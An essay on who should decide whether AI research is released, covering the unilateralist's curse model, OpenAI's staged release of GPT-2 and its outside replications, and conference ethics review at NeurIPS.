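# Who should decide whether AI research is released: authors, labs or community bodies

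## The decision to release and the unilateralist's curse (2016)

Scientists publish their results so that others can check them and build on them, and the field of artificial intelligence (AI) developed with the same practice. But some AI research can also help people who mean harm. A program that writes fluent text can write propaganda, and a method for finding flaws in software also helps people who want to break into it. Biologists, who faced this problem earlier, call such work dual-use research. In both fields, much of the argument is about who should decide whether to release it.

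In this argument, release means making any part of a piece of research available to others. A team can publish its paper without the code, or the code without the data. If it publishes the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, anyone who has them can run and alter the model. It can also keep the weights on its own machines and only let people use the model from outside. Some of these choices are easier to undo than others, because a company can cut off a customer's access, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

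Five parties could have the final say on whether AI research is released: the authors, the company or university that employs them, a conference or journal that can refuse to publish the work, a shared body set up by the field, or a government. Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, laid out a similar range for biology, from leaving everything to individual researchers and editors through to government control, and recommended against the more hands-off options.

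In 2016, philosophers made the theoretical argument against leaving release decisions to each researcher. The first large test of this question in AI came in 2019, when OpenAI initially withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2.

### The model

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) opens with a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV while working on a vaccine. Publishing could help people who build defences, but it could also give someone a devastating weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

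Everyone in the story means well, but the person who thought best of publishing decided the outcome, and that person was also the most likely to have overrated it. This is called the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning agents can act alone, a harmful act happens too often, because the agent who most overrates it acts. The name adapts the "winner's curse" of auction theory, in which the highest bidder wins but has probably overpaid, since the highest of many honest estimates tends to be above the true value.

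The mathematics is short. Suppose N agents can each release a result whose true value to the common good is V*, a number that none of them knows. Each forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error, independent of everyone else's, and releases the result if the estimate comes out above zero. If V* is negative, an agent goes wrong only when the error is larger than −V*. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x. Then one agent rightly holds back with probability F(−V*), and all N hold back with probability F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one wrongly releases is what remains:

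P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

In the paper's main example, V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so the harm is about as large as a typical error in judging it. A lone agent releases the result 15.9% of the time. The probability that at least one agent releases it is 49.9% with four agents (which the paper rounds up and describes as passing 50%), 57.8% with five and 82% with ten. As N grows, this probability approaches 100%, unless errors have an upper limit smaller than the harm.

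Even a more harmful result is likely to be released if enough agents are able to release it. At V* = −2, a single agent errs about once in 44 times, but a group of five releases the result 11% of the time and a group of a hundred releases it 90% of the time. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, raised the same worry about a real case, the laboratory synthesis of a relative of the smallpox virus. Such work may go ahead even if only one scientist in a hundred is willing to pursue it.

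This happens even if no individual is biased. In the model, individual estimates are too low as often as they are too high, so their average becomes more accurate as the group grows. The Marquis de Condorcet made the familiar case for group judgement in his jury theorem of 1785: if voters are right more often than not and err independently, the majority of a large group is nearly always right. But when anyone can act alone, the decision depends on the highest estimate rather than the average, and the highest estimate becomes less accurate as the group grows.

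### Four ways to decide

If the problem is how a group turns its members' opinions into a decision, then changing the decision rule should change the error rate even when the people and their opinions stay the same. Bostrom and colleagues plot the expected payoff of several rules for five agents. The release rates below are computed from their model, for a harmful result and for a beneficial one of the same magnitude.

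| Rule for five agents | Harmful result (V* = −1) gets out | Good result (V* = +1) gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may release | 57.8% | 99.99% |
| One named agent decides | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| A majority decides | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| All must agree | about 0.01% | 42.2% |

Requiring everyone's consent almost eliminates wrongful release, but it also suppresses more than half of the good results. This is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Under a unanimity rule each agent holds a veto, so the decision depends on the most pessimistic estimate rather than the most optimistic one. Bostrom and colleagues treat the two as one problem and give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution that the others favour. They also retell the Norse myth in which the god Baldr may leave the underworld only if everything in creation weeps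 for him, but one giantess refuses.

If good and harmful results were equally common, free release and universal veto would do equally badly in this model, and even a single decider chosen arbitrarily would do better than either. The veto overtakes the majority vote only when harmful results outnumber good ones by about eighteen to one. That ratio may hold for recipes for pandemic viruses, but it would be a bold assumption about AI research in general. Each added layer of approval that can block a risky paper moves the system closer to the universal veto in the table's last row, so anyone who proposes one should give some account of how common harmful results are.

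The majority vote works only if everyone who could release the result abides by it. Suppose the five agree to vote, but two outsiders who have made the same discovery do not. The result then stays private only if the majority votes no and both outsiders also judge it harmful. The chance of wrongful release rises from 3.1% to about 31%. Bostrom and colleagues see the same problem between states when research crosses borders, because deferring to national law lets the most permissive country decide.

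### Remedies and precedents

The paper's general remedy is the principle of conformity. Under it, someone who acts for the common good and could release or block something alone should act alone less often, by enough to cancel the curse if everyone did the same. The paper describes three ways to follow the principle.

The most obvious remedy for the unilateralist's curse is to share data and reasons before anyone acts. It is also the best remedy in the model, where five agents who pool their information and act on the average of their estimates release the harmful result only 1.3% of the time. In practice, the agents may not know of each other, and people who have seen the same evidence often still disagree. When the knowledge is dangerous, sharing it to get advice on whether to release it may already amount to releasing it.

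An agent who cannot consult anyone can still set a higher threshold for release. Experienced auction bidders bid below their own estimates because they know that winning suggests they overestimated. A researcher can likewise reason that their choice matters only if everyone else holds back, and that if everyone else does, they probably know something the researcher has missed. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high the threshold should be when V* is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With two agents, each should release only if the estimated value exceeds 0.54. With four, the threshold is 1. Four agents who follow this rule release the harmful result (V* = −1) about 9% of the time, compared with half the time for four naive agents, and still release the good one 94% of the time.

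To do this calculation, people must know how many others could act, how large everyone's errors are, and that the others are adjusting their judgement too. The authors doubt that this is often feasible. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is more hopeful, pointing out that the curse in its pure form affects only naive agents. In its simpler model, each agent privately receives a signal, "good" or "bad", which is right with a known probability. If everyone followed their signal, being the only one inclined to publish would be strong evidence of being wrong, so a rational agent would keep quiet. But if everyone keeps quiet for that reason, the others' silence carries no information, and it makes sense to publish after all. The only stable strategy is for agents who see a good signal to publish some of the time, at random.

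Suppose there are fifteen agents whose signals are right 75% of the time, and who want a paper published whenever it is more likely good than bad. Each should then publish about 15% of the time when its signal is favourable. Under the post's formulas, a harmful paper has a 43% chance of appearing, compared with almost 99% if the agents are naive and less than 2% if they decide by majority vote. Rational agents are therefore less likely to make the mistake but still often make it, and the post recommends collaboration. As evidence that people may reason this way, the post cites jury experiments, in which individuals seemed to allow for being the deciding vote, and a study of federal auctions, in which firms bid with impressive care.

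Under the remaining remedy, an agent who thinks the group is mistaken can keep that belief but defers to the group when acting. The authors' slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any shared rule will work, even letting the tallest person decide (the "one named agent" row of the table). For practical use, they suggest deferring to existing laws and customs where these would lift the curse, holding a majority vote where they would not, and imagining how a vote would go where none is possible.

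They offer two precedents from biology. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced broadly accepted guidelines for resuming the work. In 2003 a group of scientific journals agreed to screen submissions for material that could be misused and to seek outside advice on it. Two papers had prompted this agreement, one describing an engineered mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice and the other describing the assembly of poliovirus from scratch.

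Asilomar is the better precedent, because scientists actually stopped and then started again on terms they had agreed. For the journals, Bostrom and colleagues claim only that compliance may have helped, and later evidence gives little reason to claim more. *One Study, Two Paths* reported in 2012 that researchers at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences had surveyed 400 life-science journals, and that only 7.7% of the 155 that replied had a written policy on dual-use papers. According to *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, a 2021 review, editors and advisory bodies ended up in favour of publishing in each of the best-known disputes, which concerned the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, the altered bird-flu viruses and the synthetic horsepox virus. They may have been right every time, but we would expect the same result if journals were a poor place to stop anything,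 since papers reach them only once the work is done and its authors want credit for it. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* gives a legal reason as well. American policy since 1985 has left only two options for basic research, open publication or classification, and nobody could sensibly classify work already done in the open.

Any rule that relies on a group must also specify who belongs to it, and the authors leave this open. Counting only those able to release the result is easy, but millions of people may bear the consequences, and most of them may object. Those able to release it are also a self-selected group, because some people who thought the whole line of work was a bad idea will have dropped it and so lost their vote. This is a serious problem for AI, since a vote among the companies that can build a given model leaves out everyone who decided that nobody should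 build it. There is also a case for a smaller electorate that excludes any party that intends to go ahead regardless of the vote.

Widening the vote to outsiders is a problem when a result is secret, because they cannot judge it without learning what it is, and telling them releases it. *The Unilateralist's Curse* described this problem in a footnote to an earlier draft (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013). The draft proposes that insiders imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew the result. The insiders would then still make the decision, restrained only by what they imagine.

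### Objections

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the most awkward objection to the principle of conformity. They concede that it is not at all clear the world would be better if scientists and officials had always followed it, because much of what people now count as progress began with mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the US government's conduct of the Vietnam War. Most of the colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought they should stay secret, so an imagined vote among them would have gone against the leak. In the 2013 draft, Bostrom and colleagues also used Galileo as an example and called the implication embarrassing, but the published version omits him.

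They reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones. They add that the group deciding on Ellsberg's leak might include the public, who would perhaps have voted for it. And they argue that unilateral action may have done good in the past only because it offset excessive deference to authority, which has since weakened in a scientific culture that rewards originality.

I find the reply about the electorate the weakest of these.

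The principle cannot settle a dispute if people may redraw the group of voters until they get the result they want. The reply about deference is sounder, but it makes the case for conformity depend on whether people in each field are currently too bold or too timid. The 2013 draft accepts this, noting that removing the curse alone could leave things worse overall where a bias towards conformity persists. It also warns that the principle helps powerful groups hold together, and gives the example of a cartel of mafia bosses that society would rather see fall apart. An agreement among rival companies to withhold research could deserve the same suspicion.

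Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but holds that institutions often already provide the needed safeguards. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects, for example, should pass it on, because many later stages of testing exist to catch the danger. Individual caution matters where no such stages exist, and Armstrong names three conditions: a small chance of enormous harm, weak regulation, and new technology. Armstrong gives future AI, but not the AI of 2016, as a case that meets all three. This usefully narrows the principle and implies that the need for self-restraint should shrink as outside checks improve.

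In a blunter critique from the same forum as the post on rational agents, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, Hornbein (2020) argues that people hardly need another reason to conform. Social pressure, punishment and the difficulty of improving on existing practice already hold them back, and the dangers are widely understood in fields that call for caution, such as weapons technology. Hornbein concludes that those who want something withheld should argue from its specific harms. This is a fair demand, and it counts against using the curse as an all-purpose reason to keep quiet. The historical examples, which include Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, carry less weight. The curse concerns people who share a goal but judge the facts differently, whereas Schindler's and Tubman's opponents did not share their idea of the good. A commenter under the post makes much the same point about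 Galileo and Ellsberg. AI researchers also cannot assume that the dangers in their field are widely understood, because they disagree about this.

A more serious doubt about the model concerns its assumption that agents' errors are independent. If all five agents made the same mistake, every row of the table would show the same 15.9%, and neither votes nor vetoes would help. Researchers who trained together and read the same papers fall somewhere between that extreme and full independence. A shared bias is worse. If everyone overrated release by one unit, a majority vote of five would release the harmful result half the time. Bostrom and colleagues note that majority voting can still work with some correlation between voters, but it does not remove a bias toward release that all the voters share.

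The authors left self-interest out of their model to show that the problem arises without it. Real decision-makers have careers and shareholders to consider. Miller and Selgelid point out that academic rewards push scientists to publish, and that companies may give disproportionate weight to profit. These pressures do not cancel out across a group as random errors do, and a company may benefit as easily from secrecy as from release.

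The model also assumes that every agent's judgement is equally good, which was not true in the mousepox case. Microbiologists could judge whether the technique would work on smallpox, but judging whether terrorists could get hold of smallpox required access to classified intelligence, which the authors and editors lacked. Miller and Selgelid consider, among other arrangements, an independent authority of scientists, ethicists and security experts with clearance, whose rulings would bind researchers. They expect it to reduce conflicts of interest, but they also expect scientists to tend to avoid research that they might not be allowed to publish, including research that matters for defence, because they could not know the ruling until the work was finished.

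## The GPT-2 release tests one lab's decision (2019)

AI had no independent authority of this kind in February 2019, when OpenAI decided to withhold the strongest version of its new language model, GPT-2. OpenAI was a San Francisco research company that had begun as a non-profit. It had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The model could continue a few opening lines as a news story or an essay, sometimes coherently for a page or more. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of 14 February, listed the misuses that worried the company, including misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and abuse.

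OpenAI published a technical paper and a small version of the model with 124 million parameters (weights). It withheld three larger versions, the training code and the data. In May it named its approach "staged release", which means publishing smaller or weaker versions of a model first and watching for harm before publishing the next. It released the 355-million-parameter version that month, the 774-million version on 20 August and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, the intervals gave the lab time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

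Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, gives the fullest account of what happened. It draws on thousands of tweets and public documents, and on 42 interviews between 2019 and 2021 with 37 people, including OpenAI staff and researchers at universities and companies. Most of the researchers Shevlane emailed did not reply, and those who did were probably more interested in risk than their colleagues. Shevlane also could not interview several company teams that quietly withheld models, so some of the evidence about their motives comes from OpenAI staff, who had reason to think their example had been influential.

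OpenAI's staff had been trying out GPT-2 since 2018. A senior member, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered people urging the company not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Concern grew around the turn of the year, when the model was producing fluent fake news about Brexit. Cameron said that withholding the model was also symbolic, a way to break with the habit of publishing everything before the habit became dangerous. In January, Google researchers had mentioned "generating realistic, long articles" as a possible use of a related design, and OpenAI also wanted to frame the discussion before someone else released a similar model.

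Nobody outside OpenAI had a vote on the decision. In its announcement, OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure this was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model and publish it.

### What the other groups did

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the withheld GPT-2 model. Any one of them could have ended the delay by releasing its own version.

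Several companies chose not to release large models. Hugging Face, which then made conversational AI and publicly supported open-source software, announced in May that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. One of its staff told Shevlane that releasing one sooner would have been unfair to OpenAI, whose work Hugging Face had borrowed, and that the company expected the full model to come out soon anyway. The Israeli company AI21 Labs thought people were overstating the fake-news risk and doubted that anyone could suppress the technology, but it still released only a small version of its own model, out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the matter. Its approach was very close to what Bostrom and colleagues had recommended, "comply in action, defy in thought". The chip maker NVIDIA trained a model of 8.3 billion parameters and published the training code but not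 the weights, which Cameron attributed to fear of bad publicity. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard also withheld a model nearly as large as GPT-2.

In May, a team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a model built to write fake news so that researchers could study how to detect it. Human readers found its propaganda more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. The team held back the largest version but published the training code and gave the full weights to researchers who emailed. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, vetted applicants by searching for their names online, a process that Shevlane calls very insecure. In September the team released everything, arguing that similar models were already public.

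Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, came closer to ending the delay early. He spent about 200 hours on a replication and announced on 6 June that he planned to publish it unless someone changed his mind (Leahy, 2019). He had attributed OpenAI's secrecy to corporate greed. The secrecy had also made the project more attractive to him, and he told Shevlane that "it was much cooler to do something scary."

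OpenAI's policy staff called Leahy the next day and described how governments might use such a model for disinformation. This changed his view of the harm somewhat, but he still planned to publish. He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to build very capable AI safely. Shlegeris conceded that releasing this model would probably do little direct damage, but he was concerned about the precedent. He argued that one day a lab would have something truly dangerous and need time to check it, and that researchers should by then be used to letting each other wait. Leahy changed his mind at once and announced on 13 June that he would not publish.

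Leahy's model also turned out to be much weaker than he had thought. In an *Addendum* posted the same day, he compared the two models' perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On three standard tests GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, while his model scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. He had made mistakes in evaluating it and now doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2. He still withheld it, partly because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model and partly because publishing it would undercut his message. The case is good evidence that an argument about norms can persuade someone whom an argument about harm did not. But it is weak evidence about what withholding a model prevents, since this model was poor.

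On 20 August, OpenAI wrote that coordination was "difficult, but possible" and that nobody had yet released a model of GPT-2's full size. Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, ended the delay by putting one online. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues reasoned that if two master's students with no experience of language modelling could rebuild GPT-2, many other people could too. Gokaslan and Cohen had adapted code published by Grover's team, which made the model easier to rebuild even though that team had mostly respected the delay.

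In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2, with 1.6 billion parameters. Some critics had said GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be useful to malicious users, but CTRL's users could ask for a particular kind of text, such as posts in the style of a conspiracy-theory forum. Salesforce, which had consulted the non-profit Partnership on AI, said that releasing the model would help others reproduce the work and defend against misuse. It also said that self-restraint by scientists could not govern misuse, because scientists could not be expected to resist the momentum of their own work. Shevlane points out that this reasoning is arguably circular when scientists use it to justify their own release.

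### Who paid for the computing

All of these replications were expensive by a student's standards. Leahy estimated that he used about $43,000 worth of computing, and the Brown team estimated the cost of training its model once at $50,000. The whole Brown project used about $500,000 worth, though Gokaslan told Shevlane that most of this went on needless experiments and that a patient person could replicate the model for under $10,000.

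Google paid for almost all of the computing that Leahy and the Brown students used. A Google programme gave researchers free time on the company's chips, and the Grover and CTRL papers also thank Google for help with computing. Leahy had more or less given up for lack of computer memory when Google's staff asked what he was working on and offered him a much larger machine. Gokaslan explained Google's support as commercial. Training code has to suit particular hardware, so a published model that ran on Google's chips advertised them and kept later researchers using them. NVIDIA had a similar reason to publish its training code. According to Gokaslan, Google's team asked the Brown students to release their model quietly, to avoid headlines about the company handing out dangerous computing power.

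Google's generosity with computing probably did as much to shorten the delay as anyone's view of the risks, yet the usual list of possible deciders leaves out companies that sell computing. Cost also becomes less of a barrier over time. By 2024, training a model of GPT-2's class cost around $20, as Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later*.

### A partial success

Shevlane judges the staged release a partial success. A malicious person could not have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2 until about four to seven months after the announcement. The lower figure presumably refers to Grover and the upper one to CTRL. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that in 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, remotely before it released the weights, and the weights leaked after 12 days. It also says that substantial research on a model's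 social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years, so OpenAI gained a useful but not generous amount of time.

Companies were easier to coordinate than universities, which have little power to stop a paper. Industrial labs review their researchers' papers before publication and can block them, and they employ lawyers, publicists and policy staff who worry about the consequences of a release. But a company can use the same control to suppress criticism. In 2020 Google's reviewers asked Timnit Gebru, one of the company's researchers, to hold back a paper on the risks of large language models. Google cited academic standards, but many onlookers suspected that it disliked the paper's message. Gebru left the company during the dispute.

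Staged release also requires a lab to say which result is dangerous. Shevlane calls this the identification problem, and it is hard in AI because the field rewards many small papers over a few large projects, so capabilities build up gradually. One researcher mocked OpenAI because GPT-2 had improved on the previous best perplexity for a set of Wikipedia articles by only 0.8. That example was selective, since OpenAI's announcement shows a fall from 99 to 8.6 on another test, which asks a model to supply the last word of a passage. Still, GPT-2 used familiar methods on a larger scale, and no single number marked the point at which such models became risky. Having to point to something new also narrowed the discussion. OpenAI concentrated on fake text, where GPT-2 was clearly better than existing models, and said little about automated surveillance of people's writing, where existing models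 were already about as good.

When a lab calls its own model dangerous because nobody has built one like it, the warning also sounds like boasting, since it claims credit for a breakthrough. Academics already resented the industrial labs' talent for publicity, and OpenAI made this worse by briefing journalists before other scientists had seen the model, while it was moving away from non-profit status and raising money. It was reasonable to suspect a publicity motive, but outsiders cannot easily tell a sincere warning from an advertisement, which is a lasting problem for any arrangement in which the lab decides.

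### The critics' case

Many researchers objected that OpenAI had shut out the people best able to examine the model. By August it had agreements with four research groups, at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. Everyone else had to wait for the public releases. Zellers told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered his colleagues only a demonstration of a middle-sized version, with no access to the weights and no way to change how the model chose its words. They built Grover instead. The Brown students had also first wanted to study GPT-2, so by keeping researchers out, OpenAI gave them a reason to make the copies that undermined its delay.

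*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, so that auditors would not fear losing it after an unflattering report. The lab would lose that decision but still control the timetable. OpenAI had taken another approach in 2020 with GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, which outsiders could use remotely while the weights stayed on the company's machines.

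Zellers also argued that researchers needed the models to build defences, and cited Grover as proof because a modified version was good at recognising Grover's own output. It is doubtful how much protection this offered. OpenAI estimated that a detector in everyday use would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, its detector caught about 95% of the model's text, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone.

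The critics were largely right that GPT-2 was easy to replicate, although it took them longer than some had predicted. An assistant professor at New York University had expected one person with enough computing power to need a month or two.

OpenAI replied that GPT-2 was practice. Cameron told Shevlane that if publication habits did not start to change while the idea still seemed like a joke, the field would not be ready in five years, when it would matter. Some outsiders agreed that the default of open release should be questioned. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a response to a public appeal for release, challenged the near-universal belief that access to AI is good in itself.

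### Does the practice of computer security carry over?

Both sides borrowed from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program commonly warn its maker before telling the public. OpenAI called its plan "responsible disclosure", a term from that field. Gokaslan contrasted the months of waiting for GPT-2 with the usual month or so for software flaws. Salesforce's chief scientist, Richard Socher, said that releasing such models would give defenders the tools they needed, as in information security.

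Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether the comparison holds. In their framework, publication helps attackers more if they can use the knowledge and could not have obtained it otherwise. It helps defenders more if they lacked the knowledge, a good defence exists and that defence can spread easily. These conditions favour disclosing software flaws. Attackers can often find a flaw on their own, a patch may take only weeks to write and removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to everyone.

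AI misuse more often exploits ordinary social habits, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, a habit too useful to give up. Software that detects fake voices might have to listen to everyone's calls, and attackers can use a detector to find out which fakes get past it. Grover's team had seen this happen. Once the detector had filtered out the articles it could recognise, the rest were harder to catch. In some cases the main defenders are companies such as Facebook, which can do the research themselves and so gain less from someone else's paper.

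They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and that this will happen more often than in computer security. The argument is a persuasive warning against copying another field's rules. It does not settle whether to publish any particular model, because it leaves out every benefit of openness other than security and relies on reasoning and examples rather than measurements of misuse.

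Shevlane and Dafoe's most useful suggestion on who should decide is that researchers should not justify publishing by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". The Brown students had partly justified their release by saying that their replication was not unique. Every group with a copy of GPT-2 could truthfully have said the same, and if all of them had acted on it, there would have been no delay. The framework does take into account the students' other argument, that malicious people could build the model themselves. The rule is demanding, though, because a group that follows it while others publish gives up the credit without preventing the release.

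### Was this the unilateralist's curse?

The pattern looks like the unilateralist's curse. Six groups held back at least for a time or in part (Hugging Face, AI21, NVIDIA, the Facebook and Harvard researchers, Grover's team and Leahy), but the Brown students and Salesforce were enough to end the delay. OpenAI said in November that it was completing its original plan in order to provide a test case, but Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision to release.

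But the curse is a theory about harmful acts, and there is little sign that this release did harm. In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no working tools or actual cases. The Middlebury group had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but not that anyone had tried. In a Cornell survey, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, so the last stage of the release added little. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and a full-sized model had been public for less than eleven weeks. This is weak evidence that release was safe, but it gives no grounds for saying the students or Salesforce were wrong.

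The number of groups that held back is also a poor measure of how many believed release was dangerous. AI21 thought the risk was overstated, Zellers told Shevlane he was not worried, Leahy was never fully convinced of the harm, and Hugging Face held back partly out of courtesy. If everyone with a copy had voted on the danger alone, the majority might well have favoured release. OpenAI would then have been the cautious outlier, delaying a fairly harmless result for a few months.

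The best argument for deferring to OpenAI was therefore the one that persuaded Leahy, about habits that would matter later. Some evidence suggests that the habit spread. In early 2020 Google withheld the weights of a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot, citing safety and bias, and Microsoft did not share those of a 17-billion-parameter language model, which Cameron attributes to similar concerns. But if nothing happens after an early warning, people may take the next one less seriously. In an essay that Willison quotes, Jack Clark, who had led OpenAI's policy team, later compared the decision to a problem familiar to financial traders, who may be right about what is coming but still have little chance of getting the timing right.

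## Proposals and trials of conference-level review (2018 onward)

Almost a year before OpenAI announced GPT-2, a group of computer scientists proposed giving peer reviewers a part in these decisions. Peer reviewers are researchers who advise a journal or conference on which papers to accept. Most peer review in AI happens at conferences, and an acceptance helps researchers win jobs and grants. In *It's Time to Do Something*, first posted in March 2018, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) proposed that reviewers use this influence to make papers discuss harms as well as benefits. They argued that computing papers advertise their benefits and leave out their harms, as if medical researchers wrote only about what a treatment cures. Under their proposal, a paper on generating fake video would have to discuss the effects on privacy and democratic debate, with citations. As a first test of which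 harms to cover, they suggested any relevant harm that had received significant press coverage.

Hecht and colleagues would still publish a paper that seemed likely to do more harm than good, even allowing for future safeguards. They wanted reviewers of grant applications to be much stricter, and universities to count a record of harmful projects against people seeking jobs or promotion. This puts pressure on researchers when they choose a project, but still leaves authors to decide whether to release a dangerous paper they have already written.

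In August 2018, Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* contrasted Hecht's view with those of Jack Clark of OpenAI and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Clark and Scharre went further than Hecht and would withhold research in rare cases. Scharre's example was a finding that is hard to discover but easy to reproduce. This is a sensible test, but GPT-2 would hardly have met it because its methods were already familiar.

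### The NeurIPS trial

In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading AI conference, took up Hecht's idea by requiring every submission to include a broader impact statement, in which authors discuss the possible social consequences of their work. It also added a power to reject papers on ethical grounds "regardless of scientific quality or contribution", a rule quoted in Ofer's LessWrong post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to*.

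The statement did not count towards the page limit, and authors could write that it did not apply to very theoretical work. NeurIPS (2020) told authors that no paper would be rejected solely because of its statement. The review form in NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) therefore had separate questions on whether the statement was adequate and whether the work itself raised ethical concerns, for instance because it reinforced unfair bias or had "a primary purpose of harm or injury". Reviewers had to score the paper independently of their answer to the second question. If the area chair, who oversees a group of papers, shared a reviewer's concern, the paper went to ethics specialists.

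According to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* (2020), the conference planned to accept flagged papers only if ethics specialists also approved them. In practice, the specialists advised and the organisers decided. In an account quoted in Fortnow's *The Ethics Board* (2021), the organisers said they appointed an ethics adviser and 22 ethics reviewers, who looked only at flagged papers that had already received strong technical reviews. Of the thirteen such papers, the conference rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven on conditions, such as rewriting the impact statement or removing a problematic dataset. The technical reviewers, two levels of area chair and the programme chairs, who run the selection of papers, all took part in the assessment that led to the rejections.

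Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, could not tell what criteria the organisers had used. They might have had good reasons, such as a breach of professional ethics, but he thought this could be hard to distinguish from rejecting a paper because its question or answer is unwelcome. The secrecy also limits what others can learn from the trial, because the organisers' account does not indicate whether any of the four papers was dangerous in the way people feared GPT-2 might be.

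NeurIPS also allowed authors to post their submissions on public preprint sites, where papers appear without peer review, so rejecting a paper did not prevent its release.

### From trial to rule book

*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* reports that the following year NeurIPS encouraged the impact statement instead of requiring it, and gave authors a checklist and ethics guidelines. The organisers could still reject papers, but Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, described the reviews as "educational, not prohibitive". Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, and 105 ethics reviewers shared the work. The programme chairs accepted eight papers once the authors had met ethical conditions. They rejected one from the main programme because its authors could not realistically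 have made the necessary changes in time. A separate track for datasets rejected another, partly on ethical grounds.

That year's conference also produced rare evidence on how consistent such a process is. In an experiment, the organisers sent each of 882 papers to two independent committees. One set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. When two ethics reviewers read the same paper, they disagreed about a quarter of the time on whether it raised any ethical issue. Late in the process, the organisers ran keyword searches and found papers the reviewers had missed, on surveillance and on generating faces and voices.

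A single reviewer's flag was enough to start an ethics review, and 97% of the flagged papers had only one flag. This had far smaller drawbacks than giving each reviewer a veto would have, because a flag only led to a second look. The missed papers are more troubling, because a process that overlooks most of the relevant papers can still educate authors but can't be relied on to catch a rare dangerous result.

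Many of the problems reviewers caught concerned how authors had carried out their research, such as using people's data without consent. The pattern was similar at NAACL, a conference on language processing. NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) reports seven conditional acceptances, most of which required the authors to clarify how they had handled studies of human subjects. Reviewers at NeurIPS did raise misuse, marking 52 papers for inappropriate applications or impact, more than for any other concern. Some papers described attacks on systems in public use whose operators had not been adequately warned.

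Confusion over flags continued in 2022. In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) counted 419 flagged papers in the main programme; 103 of them had no apparent ethical issue and no stated category of concern. People were still asking whether a technically sound paper could be rejected on ethical grounds alone, although the 2020 call for papers had already allowed this.

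*Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics* (Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, 2023) gave the review process a firmer basis. Reviewers flagged 3.77% of submissions that year, down from 4.37%, and NeurIPS (2023) interpreted the fall as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. But the fall may only mean that reviewers flagged fewer papers carelessly, because those in the main programme now had to name a specific concern.

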